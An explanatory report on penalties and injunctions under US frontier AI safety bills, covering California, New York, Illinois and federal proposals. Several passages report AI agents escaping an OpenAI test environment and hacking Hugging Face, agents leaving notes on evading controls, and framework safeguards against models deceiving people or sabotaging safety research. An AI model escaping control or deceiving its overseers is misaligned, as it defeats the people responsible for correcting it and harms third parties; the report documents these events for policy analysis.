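# Penalties and injunctions for pre-deployment safety duties in US frontier AI bills

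## The bills, their safety duties and the ways a duty can be enforced

Since 2024, members of Congress and state lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have drafted bills that would require companies building the most powerful AI models to take safety steps before releasing one. Depending on the bill, a company would have to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, publish a plan for handling such risks, let an outsider audit its work, or hold the model back if the danger is too great. All three states have enacted such laws, but Congress has not. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

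Each safety duty needs a legal remedy to enforce it. A court might order a company not to release a model, or fine the company long after the release. What a court can do also depends on the duty itself, because a judge cannot enforce a ban that isn't in the law.

### Which models and which companies

Nearly all the bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training is the process in which a developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters by running it over large amounts of data. The operation count is a proxy for what the model will be able to do, which nobody can predict exactly before training, though a developer can estimate quite well how much computing the training will use. New York's current text, published by the New York State Senate, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold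 by splitting the work into stages.

California's SB 1047, the earliest of the bills, defined a "covered model" by cost as well as computing power. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analysed in June 2024, training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market rates for cloud computing. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also counted. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) began with the same two thresholds. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) explains that the bill, as legislators first passed it, also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on the output of a frontier model, if the computing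 cost more than $5 million.

A separate test determines which companies have the heavier duties. California's SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law all define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties, such as a basic report on each new model. In New York, though, the clause that lets the attorney general sue for penalties names only large frontier developers.

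RAISE's sponsors had wanted to measure spending on computing instead of revenue because, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains, an AI company can raise billions from investors and train advanced models while earning little or nothing. A revenue test misses that company until it starts selling. A follow-up bill now before New York's legislature, RAISE Act 2.0, covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill aims to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product.

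The federal bills vary more. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has no size test and covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The FRONTIER Act in the House uses the same computing threshold and sets duties in tiers by developer size. Coverage under the AI Kill Switch Act, also in the House, depends on whether training cost over $100 million and whether an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Taken literally, the revenue test would exclude a new system on its launch day, since it would have earned nothing the year before.

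The bills cover harms of similar severity. California, New York and Illinois now define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and set the damage threshold at $500 million.

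### Why lawmakers chose the time before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produced) loses control over who can use the model. Anyone can copy and modify the weights, and no order against the developer will bring the copies back. SB 1047 therefore required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can withdraw a model later, but neither withdrawal nor a fine helps people the model has already harmed.

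The Assembly committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a June 2024 letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The committee considered risk assessment before release a bare minimum and noted that developers already claimed to do much of it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that weighs against early, detailed rules. AI changes so fast that a legislature acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. California responded with SB 53, under which developers design and disclose their own risk management and the state gets the means to check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also expect many governments to want assurance that a model has undergone suitable safety testing before they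 allow its release, which is a stronger demand than disclosure.

A safety duty triggered by release does not cover a developer's internal use of a model, where some of the danger now arises. New York's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI had not released the model involved, so a duty that falls due only at deployment would not have applied. New York does require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the developer and the state agree on another schedule.

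### Four kinds of duty

A deployment prohibition forbids a developer from releasing a model if doing so would carry an unreasonable risk of severe harm. SB 1047 contained one, and so did the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has such a clause, and the Illinois law broadly follows those two.

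A duty to publish requires a developer to make specified documents public before or at a model's release. In New York, every frontier developer must post a transparency report on a new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers already tend to issue with a model, meets the requirement if it contains all of this information. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California's requirements for these reports are identical.

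A duty to follow one's own safety framework binds a developer to its written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. The developer chooses the danger thresholds and safeguards, so the strictness of the duty depends on how the plan is worded. A plain promise not to release any model above a given risk level is almost a ban on deploying such a model, whereas a prosecutor would find little to enforce in a promise only to "consider" the matter.

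A duty to certify or be audited requires someone inside or outside the company to vouch that the developer complied with the law. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 required an annual certification from the developer and, from 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor that the developer had to obtain before release. Illinois requires an annual outside audit that is not tied to a launch. RAISE Act 2.0 would also require annual outside audits, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

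Two of the texts bar deployment unless the developer meets procedural requirements, and neither bar depends on how dangerous the model is. In New York, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model without paying its share of the regulator's costs and keeping a current disclosure statement on file, which covers matters such as ownership and contact details. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, nobody may deploy an advanced system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program and giving the department the materials it requests.

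### The remedies, and when they act

A civil penalty is a fine that a court imposes in a civil case brought by the government. It involves no criminal conviction, and the government must show that someone suffered harm only if the statute makes harm part of the violation. All three state laws rely on civil penalties, and the state attorney general brings the case.

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed the attorney general to sue for damages, which are money a court awards to people for harm done to them. New York's RAISE Act rules out a private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue for a breach of the Act itself but may still have a claim under other law.

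An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days to preserve the status quo until a hearing. A preliminary injunction lasts while the case runs, and a permanent injunction follows judgment. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court and faces further fines or, for individuals, jail. A judge may forbid the release of a model, or may issue a compliance injunction, which only requires the developer to perform a statutory duty such as publishing its report.

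Criminal penalties require a prosecutor and proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil case usually requires only proof that a violation is more likely than not. In this field, criminal penalties mostly concern lying. Perjury is the crime of knowingly making a false and material statement under oath or under penalty of perjury. It can apply if a law requires an officer of the company to sign its safety claims in that form.

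An executive official can issue a suspension order without first going to a judge. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down a system. The official can move quickly, and a company that objects has to go to court.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model without publishing a report that the law requires. An attorney general whose only remedy is a civil penalty can sue once the breach has happened, but the public may have been using the model for a year by the time the court sets the amount. With a compliance injunction, the attorney general can force the developer to publish the report, but the developer can then release the model without breaching that duty. Preventing the release requires an injunction against deployment or a suspension order, and a statute that supports one.

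An injunction can stop a release before it happens, while a fine punishes the company afterward, but the difference is less clear in practice. Fines also work in advance to the extent that a company expects to pay them and changes its plans. Injunctions are useless if they arrive after the release. To get one in time, someone outside the company has to learn that a release is coming and learn enough about the model to persuade a judge.

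### How the bills fared

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the California Senate 32 to 1 before the Assembly committee took it up in June 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was among its sponsors, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The legislature amended the bill further and passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how and where people used them. He said this might give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose report set out the "trust but verify" approach that Wiener followed in his next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

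New York's RAISE Act took a more roundabout path. The state Senate passed it almost unanimously on June 12, 2025, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. New York's legislature can hold a passed bill for months before delivering it to the governor, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act. That leaves time for the governor to bargain for a chapter amendment by threatening a veto. The governor signs the bill as it stands, and in return legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill amending it in the new session. (Each signed act becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, hence the name.)

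Hochul first proposed text that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, Route Fifty reports. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, won back some provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents (California allows 15 days), but lost the spending test and the deployment prohibition. Hochul signed the original text on December 19, 2025. In her accompanying memorandum, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", a phrase quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, S8828, repealed and replaced that text. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to January 6, 2026, its final passage to March 11 and Hochul's signature to March 27. The deployment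 prohibition was therefore in a signed statute for 98 days.

Illinois came next, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the outside audit as the law's main difference from the California and New York models. Developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, but the duties to keep a safety framework and undergo an audit start in January 2028.

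In Congress, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has made no visible progress. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracker page *S. 2938* still listed the committee referral of September 29, 2025 as the latest action. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as one national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. As introduced, it would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One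 AI Rulebook* (2026) reports, but she had not released legislative text by the end of the month. Obernolte had not endorsed her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

| Bill | Sponsors and governors | Key dates | Latest known status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Wiener; Newsom | Senate vote 32–1; veto September 29, 2024 | Dead |
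| SB 53, California | Wiener; Newsom | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed, New York | Gounardes, Bores; Hochul | Passed June 2025; signed December 19, 2025 | Repealed and replaced March 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended (S8828) | Hochul | Introduced January 6, 2026; signed March 27, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Pritzker | Signed July 6, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from January 2028 |
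| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced September 29, 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee; no later action listed as of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | Introduced July 23, 2026 | In House committees; Trahan rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu, Moran | Introduced July 23, 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731), New York | Gounardes, Wright | Introduced end of October 2026 | Pending as of early November |

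Any federal bill still pending will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. New York's legislature also begins a new two-year term that month, so sponsors in both places will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Democrats will then control both chambers of Congress, with a Republican still in the White House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier model safety but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

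## What an attorney general must prove, and how early a case can begin

An attorney general who sues under one of these laws must prove that the developer broke a duty in it. If the law bans releasing dangerous models, this requires showing how dangerous the model is. The model's dangers hardly matter when the duty is to publish a report, because the attorney general then has to show that the report did not appear on time with the required contents.

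### The bans, and the duties that replaced them

The legislature changed SB 1047's ban before passing the bill. In the text of July 3, 2024, a developer could not offer a covered model for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable a critical harm". In the enrolled text, which both houses passed and Newsom vetoed, the risk had to be that the model "will cause or materially enable" such a harm. That would have been harder for the state to prove, since a model may be able to help someone build a weapon even if its safeguards make it unlikely that it ever will. But the enrolled ban covered every use of a model except training, reasonable evaluation and complying with the law, so it would also have applied to a developer that used a dangerous model only internally.

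New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deploying included the developer's own use of the model, with exceptions much like California's. Critical harm required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. If a human attacker caused the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attack was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and different design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented it. An attorney general suing before any attack would have had to argue all of this about a hypothetical attacker.

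The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the amending bill S8828, repeals the whole article that contained the ban and replaces it with a new one. The closest remaining provision is in the list of subjects that a safety framework must cover. It requires a large developer to describe how it handles "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy", but leaves that decision to the developer. The bill's opening findings mention developers "taking due care", but findings impose no duty.

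S8828 also postponed the Act's effective date to January 1, 2027. But when Hochul signed S8828, the original Act had already taken effect on March 19, 2026, its ninetieth day as law. New York's ban was therefore technically in force for about a week, though nobody is known to have relied on it.

SB 53 never included a ban on releasing dangerous models. A July 2025 draft let a developer release a model that posed a catastrophic risk if it published its reasons for doing so, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which described the bill as setting no particular standards for safety plans. The final law requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, and to publish transparency reports, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. New York's amended Act has the same duties in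 nearly the same words, and Illinois's SB 315 has similar ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can owe a penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report an incident, or fails "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". New York's penalty clause covers the same four breaches.

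### Reasonable assurance, reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Under the July 2024 text of SB 1047, a developer needed a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only definition of reasonable assurance was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The protocol had to identify specific tests and the results that would be good enough.

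An attorney general could have tried to prove a breach of that duty before any harm occurred by calling experts to testify that the protocol and planned tests did not justify confidence in the model's safety. For example, the biology tests might have consisted entirely of written questions when the concern was help with laboratory work. The state would have had to show only that the developer lacked good grounds for believing the model safe, not that the model was dangerous. Gaps in the science of testing would therefore have counted against the developer.

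The August amendments replaced this standard with "reasonable care". *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains the change. Reasonable care is the usual standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and means the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Whether a developer breached the duty therefore depends on how careful it was, not on whether its model turns out to be dangerous.

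The enrolled text named four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in judging care:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

Most of the evidence would have come from documents and the practices of rival companies. If every company tested badly, a defendant could have cited the others' testing in its defense, but under the words "not conclusive" a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

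The standard in both bans, "unreasonable risk", concerns the model and its release, and neither bill defined it. A court would probably have borrowed from negligence law, where judges weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of avoiding it. The harms covered are enormous by definition, so even a small chance of one might be unreasonable. But the state would have needed evidence of how likely the harm was, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that. It would have had to rely on capability tests, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and expert opinion about what an attacker would do next. Under SB 1047 it would also have had to show what the model added, because the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

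Suppose a developer finds that its model helps novices get further in culturing a dangerous virus. It adds a filter to block such requests and tests the filter for two days before releasing the model, while its rivals test theirs for two months. This difference is good evidence of a lack of reasonable care, and using it doesn't require anyone to predict an attack. To prove an unreasonable risk, the attorney general would need to know how often the filter fails, who might exploit the failures, and whether those people could complete the steps the model doesn't help with. The filter might also work very well despite the short testing, which would make an unreasonable risk harder to prove.

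An attorney general enforcing the enrolled SB 1047 could have alleged that a developer both failed to take reasonable care and broke the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, then relied on whichever breach was easier to prove. The ban was a separate duty, so in principle a developer could have broken it despite taking reasonable care. A judge might have been reluctant to reach that result, because in negligence law an unreasonable risk is roughly one that a careful person would avoid.

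### SB 1047's condition of harm or imminent threat

For most breaches by a developer, the enrolled bill would have let the attorney general recover a civil penalty only if the breach caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or if it "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

The July text allowed fines, which depended on the cost of training the model, for any violation from 2026 onward. It allowed a court to order an injunction only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August amendments moved that condition from injunctions to fines. The enrolled text lists "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies without that condition (declaratory relief is a court's formal statement of what the law requires). Calvin explained that the bill did not need its own test for injunctions because California law already reserves them for wrongs that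 threaten irreparable injury. The industry had complained most loudly about the fines.

Anthropic (2024) had made this complaint in a July 23 letter to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The company opposed "broad pre-harm enforcement", meaning lawsuits for large penalties over the adequacy of a safety protocol before anything had gone wrong. It mainly argued that nobody knew enough to set the standard, because best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research. For example, its senior staff, including the chief executive, had worked for months on its own policy, yet the company discovered many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a state agency could easily be wrong about which precautions work, and that fines would then push every developer into the same mistake.

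Anthropic wanted to rely on deterrence. Each company would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would not prescribe its contents. If a catastrophe followed and a poor protocol had materially contributed, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The threat of liability would give companies a reason to use their knowledge of their own systems, which regulators mostly lack. Anthropic would have kept enforcement before harm only if a company failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to the public.

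Wiener accepted much of this. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quoted him as believing that he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Zeff also reported that the changes would give the state less power over AI companies.

A forum comment headed *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* called the sentence in which Anthropic preferred deterrence to early enforcement "particularly concerning". Deterrence is limited here because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a release kills thousands of people, the damage may exceed the developer's whole value, and beyond that point further liability gives it no extra reason for caution. A company that expects to go under if a rival releases first may also not be deterred much by the threat of a later lawsuit. Anthropic conceded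 part of this in the same letter, writing that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's point about immature science is a good reason not to fine a company for choosing the wrong test, but it doesn't justify sparing a company that never wrote a protocol, and Anthropic had not asked for that. The enrolled text restricted fines more than Anthropic's letter proposed. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act at once against a developer that published nothing. Under the enrolled text, the attorney general could have sought an injunction ordering the developer to publish, but could have sought a fine only if the failure itself caused harm or constituted an imminent threat. Auditors who broke the audit rules and operators of large computing clusters who failed to check their customers could have been fined even if no harm resulted, though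 their fines would have been much smaller.

The condition's effect would have depended on two phrases that no court ever interpreted. An ordinary injury or some property damage would have been enough harm if the violation caused it; the harm did not have to be catastrophic. The meaning of "imminent" is less clear. If a released model might help a group build a weapon over eighteen months, the developer would argue that the danger was too far off to be imminent. The state could respond that, for a model with published weights, the last chance to prevent the harm is the day of release.

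The compromise left objections on both sides. In a second letter that August, Anthropic acknowledged that pre-harm enforcement was "substantially narrowed", but was uneasy that auditors would have to measure compliance with a duty as open-ended as reasonable care. In an August 19 letter to the speaker of the Assembly, the signatories welcomed the changes but still found substantial problems in the bill's underlying design (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

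The RAISE Act as passed by New York's legislature did not include SB 1047's harm condition, so any violation of its safety section could lead to a fine or an injunction. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which are now law, have no harm condition for fines either. A case for a fine can therefore begin sooner under these two laws than it could have under the enrolled SB 1047, because a developer that releases a model without its transparency report is liable the same day.

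| Text | Main duties at or before release | What the attorney general must prove | Harm or imminent threat needed for a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | No release at unreasonable risk; protocol giving reasonable assurance | The risk, or a protocol too weak to justify confidence | No |
| SB 1047, enrolled | No release or internal use at unreasonable risk; reasonable care | The risk, or a lack of care | Yes, for most breaches by a developer |
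| RAISE Act as passed | No deployment at unreasonable risk; appropriate safeguards; published protocol | The risk, or missing safeguards or documents | No |
| SB 53 | Publish framework and transparency report; follow the framework | A missing or deficient document, or a departure from the framework | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No |

### Enforcing a plan that the developer wrote

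In the current state laws, a developer's duty to follow its own framework comes closest to regulating what it does with a dangerous model. New York's Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover but sets no minimum for any of them. The subjects include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. A framework that skipped one would presumably not be a "compliant document", and the attorney general could sue over the gap.

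The developer may also rewrite the framework without any official's approval. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. On a literal reading, a company could loosen a safeguard, immediately release a model that the old version would have barred, and disclose the change only afterward, within 30 days of making it. California's law has the same 30-day rule.

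If a developer changes its framework, the old version still governs what it did while that version was in force, so a change made after a release does not excuse a breach at the release. An attorney general would need dated internal records to show which version applied on the day. The developer must publish the change and its reasons, and the rules on misleading statements cover what it publishes. The transparency report also helps the attorney general, because a large developer must summarise in it both its risk assessments and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. If the report omits a required step, the attorney general can reasonably ask whether the developer took it.

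Vague drafting is harder to deal with. SB 1047 would have required a protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. New York's amended Act requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles each subject, but a detailed description can consist largely of intentions. Specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, so the duty gives company lawyers a reason to remove specifics.

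### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 showed what a case about a broken safety framework might look like. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The week before, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

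OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had included this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. Its staff had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also wrote in the model's system card that it was applying the safeguards for the high cybersecurity level without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

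The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments in 2024, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a plan of its own choosing, follow it, and be honest about it.

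The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, and would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official action over the release is publicly known.

If the state had sued, the parties would have argued first about what a passage in OpenAI's policy document meant. No court has decided how to read such documents. In contract disputes, judges often resolve an ambiguity against whoever drafted the text, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to construe penalty laws narrowly, which would help it. If OpenAI's reading had prevailed, the attorney general would then have had to prove that the model did have long-range autonomy. Because the state carries the burden of proof, the lack of a good test would have favoured OpenAI. The statement in the safety report might also have changed the framework, even though OpenAI meant only to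 explain it. In that case, OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

A court could have decided all of this without asking whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe to release.

### Who can sue, and how they would find out

The Midas Project could not bring the case itself. Under SB 53, an action for penalties can be "brought only by the Attorney General", and both versions of the RAISE Act exclude private suits for violations. This protects developers from rivals and campaigners who might sue over every launch, but it leaves the decision to sue with one elected official in each state, who has a limited staff and many other laws to enforce.

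To act before a release, an attorney general has to know about it in advance, and neither California's law nor New York's guarantees any warning. A developer can publish its transparency report at the same time as the model. SB 1047 would have required a developer to send the attorney general a redacted copy of its protocol before starting to train a covered model, and to supply the full version on request. The protocol would have described how the developer planned to test the model, but the attorney general might not have received the results until the statement of compliance, due up to 30 days after the model first went into use. The RAISE Act as passed set no minimum interval between sending the protocol and releasing the model, so a large developer could wait until just before deployment to send it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which could then ask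 for a version with almost no redactions. The developer also had to keep its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Under the amended Act, most of the confidential information goes to an office other than the attorney general's. Large developers send their quarterly summaries of internal-use risks to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* identifies as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). These summaries may be the only routine filings that describe a model before its release. DIGIT must consider passing them to the attorney general where appropriate, but it does not have to do so. California's equivalent reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.

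Incident reports go to the same offices, but by definition they come after something has gone wrong. New York's amendment also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Under the original Act, a developer had to report, among other things, a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended definition mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company would have met the original definition fairly easily, but under the amended one lawyers could argue for months about whether the agents had deceived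 their developer.

Sometimes a developer does not know that its own system caused an incident, so a deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident does not help much. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI on August 3 about the Hugging Face attack, relying on news reports and the companies' published accounts. According to their letter, OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

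Employees are more likely than any filing to reveal a problem in time to act on it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but Attorney General Letitia James has invited reports. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes her September 2026 alert to the industry, which directed workers to a secure portal for confidential complaints. The alert cited the RAISE Act, along with New York's data-security law and the federal law against computer hacking, both of which were already in force.

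Audits are slower, because an annual auditor may arrive months after a launch. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a redacted copy of each annual audit report and the full version on request. The Assembly committee that examined SB 53 proposed audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Attorneys general can also subpoena documents under their general investigative powers, though they first need some idea of what to ask for. The letter to OpenAI shows how broad a request can be. It listed 11 categories of material for the company to preserve, including everything about the unreleased model, any notes in which agents left instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls, and staff concerns about the safety of testing.

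Like SB 1047, a New Mexico proposal would require developers to give the state something before training, in this case a notice due 30 days ahead. Since a large training run can last several months, the state would know about a model long before anyone could release it. The state would not know much about the danger, because there would be no model to test, but investigators would learn which company to question and roughly when.

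New York has done the most to prepare for enforcement. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit is part of her office's Economic Justice Division and will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to other investigations. She is still hiring lawyers for it. The state has also opened a registration portal, which large developers must use by January 1, 2027. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would proceed against a company that failed to register. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. California's attorney general, Rob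 Bonta, had announced plans a year earlier to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

### The cases filed so far

By the end of November 2026, no attorney general was publicly known to have filed a case under a frontier AI law. Only SB 53 was in force by then, so the record covers one state and eleven months. States had sued AI companies under other laws. Attorneys general have generally relied on broader consumer-protection laws, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging defective products, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

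In the case nearest to frontier safety, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two legal theories, public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, missed signs that its agents were escaping, and assured the public that its testing was under strict control. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

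Bonta can sue under SB 53, but press accounts of the suit mention no claim under it. The facts suggest that such a claim would have been awkward. Because the attack happened before any release, he would probably have had to rely on OpenAI's duty to follow its own framework. That would have required him to find a specific commitment about test environments in the framework and prove that the company had not kept it. To prove a public nuisance, by contrast, he must show an unreasonable interference with the public's safety, regardless of what OpenAI's policies promised.

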